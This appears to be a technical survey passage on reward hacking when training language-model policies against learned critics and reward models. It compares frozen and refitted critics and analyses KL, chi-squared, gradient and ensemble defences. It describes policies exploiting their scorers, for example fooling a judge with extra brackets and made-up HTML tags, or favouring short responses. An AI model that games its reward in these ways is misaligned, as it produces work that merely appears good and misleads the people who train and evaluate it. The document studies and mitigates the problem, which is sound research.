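The critic is a copy of the policy's network with a small output network, or head, on top. A simpler design averages the critic's internal features over all positions and makes one estimate from the average, so its gradient pushes the features at every position in the same direction. The main design makes a separate estimate at each position and pools them, so each position gets its own direction. Every position is trained to predict the outcome of the whole answer, so the estimates do not measure the quality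 of individual tokens. On Sudoku, they separated wrong cells from right ones within failed grids with an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.63. The per-position critic still trained a better Game24 policy, with a best accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 51.2% for the simpler design.

Before training the policy, the researchers fitted the critic to 16,000 answers from the starting policy that the verifier had marked. In the refitted run, the policy answers 32 more training puzzles after every update, and the verifier marks them. These marked answers go into a buffer that holds the latest 16,384, and the critic's head takes two small training steps on samples from it. The rest of the critic, which is most of it, stays frozen.

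The table includes four further variants. The starting policy solved 44.0% of new puzzles.

| Critic during policy training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Head refitted | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Whole critic refitted | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Head refitted, but without the policy's latest guess as input | 47.0% | 12.9% |
| Head refitted, but on a copied network with no fine-tuning | 51.7% | 13.4% |
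| Head refitted, but starting from random parameters | 37.9% | 4.1% |

Refitting the head delayed the collapse and raised the peak by 9 points. Refitting the whole critic kept training stable but lost most of that gain. The researchers had expected such a drawback because changing the whole critic after each step also changes the policy's objective.

The two main runs differ in both the amount and timing of data. Over 1,500 iterations, the refitted critic received about 48,000 extra verified answers, three times as many as in pretraining. The researchers report that pretraining the frozen critic on more answers did not prevent exploitation, which suggests that timing matters more than amount, but they give no figures for those runs.

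### Why a more accurate frozen critic did not help

The frozen critic was very accurate on the starting policy's answers. At step 32, its top choice among eight attempts at the same puzzle was correct 96% of the time, compared with 53% for a random choice. More pretraining data can improve this accuracy, but the data comes from the starting policy and gives little information about the states that a later policy will reach. The policy also follows the critic's slope, which pretraining constrains only indirectly.

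One test measured how far the critic's initial slope stays useful. The researchers averaged the starting critic's update direction over 1,024 answers from the starting policy and moved the policy along it in a single step. Moving it a quarter or half as far as a run with a refitted critic moves in 750 iterations raised accuracy on new puzzles by just over 4 points. Moving it the full distance changed accuracy by −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

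The useful distance varies with the task. On Countdown, a similar puzzle with more numbers and a different target each time, the full-length step still raised accuracy by 3.9 points. The useful distance also depends on the optimiser, which normally rescales the gradient for each parameter. Without that rescaling, a half-length step on Game24 reduced accuracy from 43% to zero. More than 90% of the gradient's squared length lay in 1% of the parameters, so the step moved a few parameters far beyond the region where the critic had data.

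Using log-odds as the objective probably made the collapse worse. A probability can't rise above 1, and its slope shrinks as it gets close. At 3 logits, the frozen critic's average at iteration 250, the probability's slope is 4.5% of the log-odds' slope. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the policy could keep raising the average until it passed 80. With a refitted critic, switching to the probability lowered final accuracy by 6.1 points, because the policy learned less from answers whose outcome was nearly decided. None of the runs combined the probability objective with a frozen critic, so its protective effect is an inference. The optimiser's rescaling would also offset some of the shrinking slope.

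The critic's slope is also a consistent training signal. The researchers split 256 answers at random into two halves and computed an average update from each. The two averages had a cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For sampled updates, which use only the verifier's reward, the similarity was near zero even with 2,048 answers. This consistency lets the policy learn quickly from a good critic, but it probably speeds up exploitation too, since an error in the slope pushes the policy the same way batch after batch.

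### What refitting can correct depends on the labels

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, made a similar comparison with a process reward model. Their method, PRIME, avoids the need for labels on individual steps. The reward for each token is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is a language model that serves as the process reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards over a response predicts whether the verifier will accept it. Every response the policy writes during training therefore provides a label, and the process reward model can learn from each batch.

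Cui and colleagues compared two runs that began with the same process reward model, trained on 500,000 extra responses by other language models. They kept the model fixed in one run and updated it in the other, and tracked how often it scored a correct response above a wrong one. The fixed model's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the accuracy of the updated models rose. The run with updates also produced the better policy.

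An updated process reward model with no prior training as a reward model did even better. It began as a copy of the starting policy and initially gave every token a reward of zero, so it learned to assign rewards only from the current policy's responses. Cui and colleagues suspect that the pretrained version suffered from distribution shift because other models had written its training data.

These runs are weaker evidence about exploitation than the Game24 runs. The policy received the verifier's reward on every response, even when the process reward model was fixed, and the fixed model's errors did not lead to a reported collapse. The fixed model's falling accuracy shows that it became less reliable, but not how much the policy exploited it.

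Researchers knew the danger of a frozen critic well before they trained language models this way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play video games using a reward predictor learned from comparisons of short clips. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some policies for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed worked better.

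Refitting is much less useful when the labels come from the reward model itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tested this as a baseline. After each policy update, the researchers took the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, labelled the higher-scoring one as better, and updated the reward model's scoring head on these pairs. On dialogue with GRPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate slightly, from 22.7% to 23.5% for a 3-billion-parameter policy and from 29.5% to 32.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On summarisation, it lowered the win rate from 75.2% with the frozen reward model to 67.0%.

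Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to a response that uses a trick and 0.6 to an honest response of the same quality. If the model is refitted on labels made from its own scores, the trick is labeled as better, and reducing the training loss widens the gap. With labels from a human or a verifier, the same procedure could narrow the gap.

The full method in that study did beat the frozen reward model, reaching 25.8% and 35.6% on dialogue and 81.0% on summarisation. It also used self-made labels, but it gave the reward model the policy's internal activations as an extra input. The reward model's accuracy on a preference test rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Replacing the extra input with random noise removed the benefit, so the activations evidently carried useful information about quality.

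Refitting a critic on a fixed dataset adds no outcomes from the new policy. This helps explain why Brandfonbrener and colleagues often got better results from a frozen critic in offline training, while a refitted critic did better on Game24. The Game24 critic received verified results for the policy's latest answers, including answers the critic had overrated.

### When refitted critics fail too

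For the three weakened critics in the Game24 table, final accuracies fell to between 4% and 13%, even though the researchers refitted the critics' heads on verified outcomes after every policy update. A head can only recombine the features that the rest of the critic computes. If those features are nearly the same for a correct answer and an exploit, more labels may not help the head tell them apart. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the critics' test results. Without the policy's latest guess as input, the critic's top choice among eight attempts was correct only 59% of the time, compared with 55% by chance.

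Refitted critics can also fall behind the policy. On Countdown, the critic that makes a single pooled estimate fell behind, and the policy's accuracy rose at first and then fell. This happened even though the training algorithm measured the critic's AUC on the newest 256 results every 10 iterations and gave the critic eight extra training steps if the AUC was below 0.9. The per-position critic trained a better policy under the same rules.

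On the same answers, the two critic designs predicted outcomes equally well and produced policy updates with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.90, so a fixed test would not have predicted which design would do better. To check whether the critic caused the difference, the researchers swapped the critics of two Game24 runs at iteration 250. Performance rose in the run that received the per-position critic and fell in the other, and each policy ended at the level typical of its new critic.

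On Sudoku, accuracy on new puzzles declined with both designs, even though both kept an AUC of about 0.98 on the latest training results. An up-to-date critic with a high AUC therefore does not guarantee progress. The policy may have exploited errors that the AUC does not capture, such as errors in slope, or it may have overfitted the training puzzles, which a check on training results can't detect.

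In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger showed that the critic in DDPG overestimates values even while it learns from fresh experience. As in offline training, the policy favours actions the critic overrates. Bootstrapping then carries those overestimates back to earlier states, because the critic's targets include its own value estimates.

TD3 trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates in the training targets, and updates the policy half as often as the critics. The Game24 critic's targets are verified final outcomes, so errors in its estimates don't carry over into its targets.

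*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that exploit critics even though the critics never stop learning. The policies control simulated robots and, like the Game24 policy, turn noise into an action over several steps. A group of critics learns from a growing record of the robot's experience, using bootstrapped targets. The policy samples many actions for each recorded state, and training makes the actions with the highest estimates more likely. Training uses the critics' estimates but not their gradients, so this kind of exploitation does not require differentiating through the critic.

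The critics score far more actions than the robot carries out, so most of the actions that shape the policy never produce a real outcome. The policy can find an overrated action long before the critics receive any evidence about it. This imbalance is a plausible reason continual refitting was not enough, although Patil and colleagues do not test it separately.

Patil and colleagues observed that the robots quickly learned to finish tasks faster, while their success rates fluctuated or stopped improving. They attribute this to overexploiting the critics, but the reward may be partly responsible. The robots received −1 for every time step until they finished the task. If an attempt can last up to 400 steps, a policy that always succeeds in 200 steps gets −200. A policy that succeeds in 100 steps 70% of the time and otherwise fails gets −190 on average, so the true return favours the less reliable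 policy even with perfect critics.

The results with camera images are clearer evidence of critic error. Patil and colleagues gave the policy and the critics either images or exact object positions. Training worked when the critics had exact positions and failed when they had only images, whichever input the policy had. Critics probably learn less accurate values from images, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. Averaging the critics' targets over several possible next actions helped only a little.

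Ignoring estimates on which the critics disagreed worked better. The modified method updates the policy on an action only if every critic gives its advantage the same sign, and then uses the estimate closest to zero. If three critics estimate advantages of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the action receives 0.1. If one of them estimates −0.1 instead, the action has no effect on the policy. This change made training with images stable, but adding imitation of past successes alone did not. Agreement between critics had been a poor safeguard in Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on a fixed dataset. The results may differ because Patil and colleagues' robots kept acting, so even an error shared by all the critics could eventually lead to an outcome that corrected it.

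### How often to refit, and on what

The number of updates between refits matters less than how far the policy moves in that time, so a critic can be several updates old without much harm if each update is small. In the Game24 experiment, the buffer covered the last 512 iterations, about a third of the run. The critic therefore learned from a mixture of current and much older policies, but it still kept the policy stable.

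If the policy suddenly produced only wrong answers that the critic overrates, at 32 new answers per iteration, they would make up 10% of that buffer after about 51 iterations. About 13 of the 128 answers the head trains on per iteration would then be examples of the exploit. The policy's learning rate has to be low enough for the critic to be corrected in time. Raising it would have much the same effect as refitting less often.

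Very frequent updates may bring little extra benefit. By default, PRIME scores each batch before updating its process reward model on that batch. Cui and colleagues also tried updating the model first and then rescoring the batch. This made the scores more accurate but hardly changed the policy's training reward, so a delay of one update was harmless in their set-up. None of these studies gradually lengthened the interval between updates to find where exploitation begins.

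*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to keep a critic current in much larger language models, with up to 397 billion parameters. The critic learns from the verifier's results on every new batch of responses. Its learning rate is five times the policy's, and it makes two passes over each batch while the policy makes one. The critic's targets are the final results, so it does not bootstrap.

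The policy's advantages do bootstrap, with a $\lambda$ that depends on the length $T$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,T}$$

For long responses of any length, this gives the verifier's final result a direct weight of about 51% in the first token's advantage, compared with almost zero for a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. The critic's errors can still influence the policy through the other 49%.

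Shen and colleagues also broadened the critic's training data before policy training began. At first, only 5.0% of the policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct. After 1,600 training steps, 61.8% were. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses would learn that very long responses almost always fail. If it stayed frozen, it would later underrate them badly, and using its score as a reward would push the policy towards shorter ones. Li and colleagues' frozen critic was also biased towards shorter responses.

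To avoid this, Shen and colleagues pretrained a critic on responses from policies of different strengths, including stronger ones from earlier experiments, and compared it with a critic trained only on the initial policy's responses. The broader data made the critic more accurate early in training, but the gap narrowed as the other critic learned from new responses. After 1,600 steps, the two policies averaged 80.8% and 79.9% on seven benchmarks. The broader set was also five times as large, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. Refitting largely made up for poor initial coverage here, whereas a frozen critic could not have learned from the new responses.

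With one response per prompt, a 35-billion-parameter policy trained this way kept most of its gains for 1,600 steps, while two methods without a critic improved early and then declined. This is good evidence that a well-maintained critic can support long training runs. Shen and colleagues did not train a policy with a frozen critic, so the result can't show whether refitting was the reason. Maintaining the critic made each training step take 27% to 40% longer than in a comparable method without one.

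### How the experiments compare

The table brings together the main experiments. "Own scores" means that the scorer supplied the labels for its own training.

| Experiment | What was refitted | Labels for refitting | When exploitation appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24, frozen critic | Nothing | None | After iteration 250; almost no puzzles solved by 1,500 |
| Game24, full recipe | Critic's head, after every policy update | Verifier | Not seen in 1,500 iterations |
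| Game24, weakened critics | Critic's head, after every policy update | Verifier | Accuracy at 4% to 13% by the end |
| Cui and colleagues, fixed scorer | Nothing | None | Scorer's accuracy fell gradually; no collapse reported |
| Cui and colleagues, PRIME | Whole process reward model, every batch | Verifier | None reported |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, head only | Scoring head, every training step | Own scores | Timing not reported; worse than a frozen scorer on summarisation |
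| Patil and colleagues, basic method | All critics, continually | True rewards and the critics' own later estimates | Early in training; no progress with image-based critics |
| Shen and colleagues | Critic, every batch | Verifier | None reported in 1,600 steps |
| Li and colleagues, pass-or-fail reward | Nothing | None | Slow rise in false passes over 300 steps |

Only the Game24 and PRIME experiments compare a fixed scorer with a version of the same scorer updated on labels from a verifier. Both favour updating, Game24 by a wide margin. But the Game24 result comes from one small model, trained on one kind of puzzle with a method that ordinary language models do not use.

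In the last row, the policy did not collapse even though the critic was also frozen. Several differences could explain this, but no experiment varies them one at a time.

The difference in rewards is the most likely explanation. The Game24 policy could always gain by raising the critic's log-odds, whereas Li and colleagues' pass-or-fail reward stops rising once a response passes. Li and colleagues also trained policies on the raw score of a similar frozen critic, and those policies soon lost accuracy, which supports this explanation. Those runs also used sampled updates, which don't follow the critic's gradient, so avoiding the gradient is not enough to prevent exploitation.

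Sampled updates may slow the policy's exploitation of the critic, because the policy first has to produce, by chance, an answer that the critic overrates. Patil and colleagues' results suggest that this protection weakens when the policy can easily try many actions.

The critics' training data also differed. Li and colleagues' critic learned from about 35 times as many verified answers as the Game24 critic, including some from a later policy. The Game24 critic's answers all came from the starting policy. Better coverage probably delayed exploitation of Li and colleagues' critic, although pretraining on more answers from the starting policy did not prevent exploitation in the Game24 runs.

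Finally, Li and colleagues' runs may have been too short for a collapse to occur. At iteration 250, the Game24 policy was still solving 78% of its training puzzles, so anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the frozen critic worked. Step counts in the two experiments are not directly comparable because the batch sizes and learning rates differ, but false passes were still accumulating when Li and colleagues' runs ended.

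Separating these explanations would require a policy that learns well from both sampled rewards and the critic's slope. The Game24 model is a poor candidate because sampled updates raised its accuracy by only 3.4 points. GPT-2, an older language model that writes one token at a time, gained 18.7 points on the same puzzles from sampled updates with the verifier's reward. Training GPT-2 against a critic's raw score and against a pass-or-fail version of that score, with the critic frozen in some runs and refitted in others, would at least separate the effect of the reward's form from the effect of freezing.

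## KL penalties and other limits on how far the policy moves

A common defence against exploitation is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy. Scorers tend to be most accurate on outputs that resemble their training data, so a policy that stays close to the reference policy should encounter fewer large scoring errors. How well this works depends on how the penalty measures distance. Neither Li and colleagues nor the Game24 researchers used such a penalty.

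### The penalised objective and its best policy

The usual objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the average learned score $U$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of each nat in units of reward. To find the policy that maximises $J$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

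Rearranging gives $U(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the tilted policy from earlier with $\eta = 1/\beta$. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) notes that $\pi^*$ is infeasible to compute directly because $Z$ sums over every possible output. Training therefore only approximates it.

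Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among outputs with equal scores. With a pass-or-fail reward, many different policies would pass every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as $\beta$ shrinks, the penalty selects the one that matches the reference policy restricted to passing outputs. If a tenth of the reference policy's passing outputs are wrong, a tenth of the optimal policy's passing outputs are wrong too, at any $\beta$.

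A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference policy's mixture of right and wrong answers can be better or worse than no penalty. In one experiment with an imperfect verifier in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), unpenalised training reduced the share of wrong answers among accepted ones by 10 percentage points. A KL coefficient of 0.3 cancelled this improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, unpenalised training made wrong answers more common, so staying with the reference policy's mixture would have helped.

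### What the penalty guarantees

As before, let the learned score be true value plus error, $U = V + X$. Suppose that the error averages zero under the reference policy and has Gaussian-like tails of scale $\sigma$, meaning that for every $t > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{tX}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this condition exactly.

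The derivation above shows that $J(\pi)$ is at most $\beta \log Z$ for any score. Taking $tX$ as the score and setting $\beta = 1$ gives

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{tX}\right] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

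$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Aouad and colleagues use the same argument to limit the gain in true reward. The argument can also be applied to the error, and this does not require error and quality to be independent. If $\sigma = 1$ and the learned score has risen by 3 at a divergence of 2 nats, error accounts for at most 2 of the rise, so true reward must have risen by at least 1.

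The value of $\sigma$ is hard to know. In the earlier example of the scorer that overrates broken-off solutions, the error is 2 on one output in 10,000 and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.02. Using that as $\sigma$ would limit the average error to 0.06 at 4.8 nats, but the actual average error was 1.15. The smallest $\sigma$ that meets the condition is 0.47, which gives a limit of 1.44. An ordinary test set would provide little information about this larger $\sigma$, because its value depends on the rare outputs.

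The guarantee also weakens for longer outputs, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 5,000 tokens, which raises the limit to $14\sigma$.

### An exploit that costs less than one nat

Without Gaussian-like tails, a small KL divergence guarantees very little. Suppose one output has a probability of $q = e^{-100}$ under the reference policy and an error of 1,000. A new policy writes it with probability $\alpha = 0.01$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The divergence is

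$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q} \approx 0.01 \times (100 - 4.61) - 0.01 = 0.94 \text{ nats}$$

The learned score rises by $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. With Gaussian-like errors of scale 1, the same divergence could have raised it by at most 1.4. The exploit needs little KL divergence because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an output is under the original policy, multiplied by how often the new policy writes that output.

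The best policy under the penalty goes much further than 1%. If all other outputs score about zero, its odds of writing the exploit are $e^{1000/\beta - 100}$. At $\beta = 11$ the policy writes the exploit about once in 9,000 attempts, and at $\beta = 9$ it does so almost every time. The experiments below use far smaller coefficients.

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, uses the same mechanism to prove that heavy-tailed errors allow huge scores at a tiny KL divergence. With such errors and a fixed KL limit, the policy gains more by making the exploit more extreme than by using it more often.

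These policies exist, but training on sampled outputs may not reach them. An output with probability $e^{-100}$ would almost never be sampled unless smaller errors along the way made it more likely.

### What happens when researchers vary the coefficient

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping in runs where the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, but the learned score was higher with one, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They therefore used no penalty in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

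Some later results support this. Liu and colleagues tried KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1 against a judge that did not reason, and the policy exploited the judge in much the same way every time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded policies for being certain of their own answers, and a penalty delayed the resulting collapse but did not prevent it.

Other experiments show a clearer benefit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant that began with a win rate of 26.3% against reference answers. Training raised this to 44.2% without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Both runs used early stopping, so the penalty seems to have done more than stop training at a good moment. However, the researchers tuned the penalty's coefficient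 for each model size, and the unpenalised run had no equivalent setting.

A KL penalty can also be too weak to prevent reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to write summaries. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001, the gold score collapsed. With 0.01, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats and then fell, and the final win rate was 21.0%, compared with 15.7% before training. Coefficients from different studies are hard to compare because their effect depends on the scale of each study's reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

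### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training reasoning models, removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because policies tend to exploit reward models. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo were also trained without the penalty when using rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

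The formula for the best policy shows that a KL penalty can keep the policy from learning a rare correct solution. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With a pass-or-fail reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy solves it 96% of the time. At $\beta = 0.3$ it solves it only 3% of the time, because the reward no longer outweighs the penalty for such a large change. The figures are the same if the answer that passes is wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction of the change.

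Ackermann and colleagues compared two sources of reward for training policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One was a rule, and the other was a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as judge, which was given the true answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems. The last column is for gradient regularisation, an alternative to the penalty described below.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
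|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule as the reward, the penalty did not help, and the smaller policy scored 8 points lower with it. With the judge as the reward, the larger policy ended far below its starting accuracy unless it was restrained. Unrestrained policies learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The largest gap, 1.9% against 55.5%, appears to come from single runs, but the overall pattern supports *DAPO*'s choice to use a verifier without a penalty.

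Training with a verifier can still require a KL penalty, because the verifier may have errors and training can fail for other reasons. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With that coefficient, a KL divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01, so the penalty was probably stabilising the updates more than deterring exploitation.

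A frozen critic is more like the judge than the rule. Without a penalty, the policy in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* exploited its frozen critic, and so did Li and colleagues' policies when the reward was the raw score. Dropping the penalty therefore looks unsafe when the reward is a frozen critic's raw score.

It is less clear that a KL penalty would have kept those runs from failing, since neither study tried one. Li and colleagues' policy exploited the raw score by writing shorter responses, which were not rare to begin with. If a tenth of the reference policy's responses are short, a policy that always writes short ones can have a KL divergence of as little as $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats, which is a penalty of 0.023 at $\beta = 0.01$. The critic's average score differed by as much as 0.31 between short and long correct responses.

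An exploit also incurs little KL penalty if it changes only a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this point about policies rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Such a policy is penalized at every step if it changes its reasoning, but only on a few tokens if it changes just the final answer. The penalty therefore steers the policy towards settling on one answer without reasoning any better.

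### Limits without a fixed reference

Moving the reference policy is one way to allow more improvement. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced it with the current policy, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved between resets. In theory, the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In their experiments, resets did better than every fixed coefficient they tried. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty.

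Their explanation is that long training between resets leads the policy to a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely alter the learned score. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the score. **Gradient regularisation** seeks flat regions directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \gamma\,\left\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\right\|^2$$

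This method had the highest accuracy in every row of the table above without penalising distance from the starting policy. It raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating outputs. But it does not protect against an error that is broad and flat, such as a steady preference for longer answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could even favour such errors, though they did not see this happen.

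*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) restricts which experiences the policy learns from, not how far the policy moves. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy will do, using a learned reward model and critic that are frozen during the comparison. The agent keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the estimate.

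In one task, an agent is supposed to push a box up, but a faulty button gives 5 points and leads it to push the box down. The frozen estimator learned from data without the button, so it gives a low score to the copy of the agent that learns to press the button. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs starting data free of exploits, and each check requires extra training and test runs, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

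### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty makes rare outputs much more expensive. It uses the average squared change in probability relative to the reference policy:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

In the exploit that cost 0.94 nats, this divergence is about $\alpha^2/q$, or $3 \times 10^{39}$.

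It also gives a guarantee that does not depend on the tails. If the error averages zero under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\right)X\right] \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the ordinary standard deviation of the error, which developers can estimate from labelled outputs of the reference policy. Since the penalty $\beta\chi^2$ grows faster than this limit, the learned score minus the penalty can never exceed true reward by more than $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is 0.05, however far the policy moves. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this kind of cancellation to prove guarantees for a method that trains directly on preference data. It also describes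 the trade-off in choosing $\beta$: a small value allows more overoptimisation, while a large one biases the policy towards the reference.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty the factor grows exponentially. The table shows how often the best policy would produce three kinds of output at $\beta = 0.1$. Correct answers score 1, the exploit scores 1,000 and all other outputs score 0.

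| Output | Reference policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to an easy problem | 50% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Correct answer to a hard problem | 0.1% | 96% | 0.6% |
| Exploit with a probability of $e^{-100}$ | Almost never | Almost always | Almost never |

The chi-squared penalty blocks the exploit but also prevents nearly all of the improvement on the hard problem. A much smaller coefficient, about 0.001, would let the policy solve the hard problem half the time but would weaken the guarantee. The penalty therefore works better when good outputs are already fairly common than when the policy must learn something it could rarely do. Conservative Q-learning lowers a critic's estimates by a multiple of the same divergence and is overcautious for a similar reason.

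*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits. An ordinary penalty compares only the choice of action in each state. A robot could take one unusual action, reach a place the reference policy never visits and act normally there, and only the first action would be penalised. Penalising the visits themselves also covers everything the robot does in the new place.

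The strength of the penalty depends on the correlation $r$ between learned and true reward under the reference policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states it, the coefficient is $\sigma_U\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward. In units of standard deviations, and writing $\Delta$ for a rise over the reference policy, the guarantee behind this is

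$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{learned}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

At a divergence of 1, if the learned reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 when $r = 0.9$ and by at least 0.27 when $r = 0.5$.

In all the simulated environments in *Correlated Proxies*, penalising changes in which states the policy visits led to higher true reward than penalising changes in its action choices. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive to the coefficient than KL penalties and often did better. Penalising changes in state visits requires training an extra network to estimate the divergence. For a language model, the two approaches are mostly equivalent, because the state is the text so far and the divergence over whole outputs already covers it.

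### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Ensembles penalise disagreement between reward models instead of the policy's distance from its starting point. Developers train several reward models and use their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. They expect separately trained models to make different errors on unfamiliar outputs.

Averaging the scores of several models helps only with errors that the models don't share. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, averaging three models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 18%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. A penalty for disagreement also misses shared errors. If three models all give an exploit 0.9, it keeps its full score. The penalty can also reduce the reward for an unusual but correct answer, such as one that gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Ono and colleagues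 report that Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced exploitation, and that Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploited features on which all the models agreed.

Ono and colleagues' experiments show both the protection and its drawback. The table gives post-training win rates against human-written answers. The single reward model and the ensemble of three were similar in total size.

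| Task | Policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble with disagreement penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
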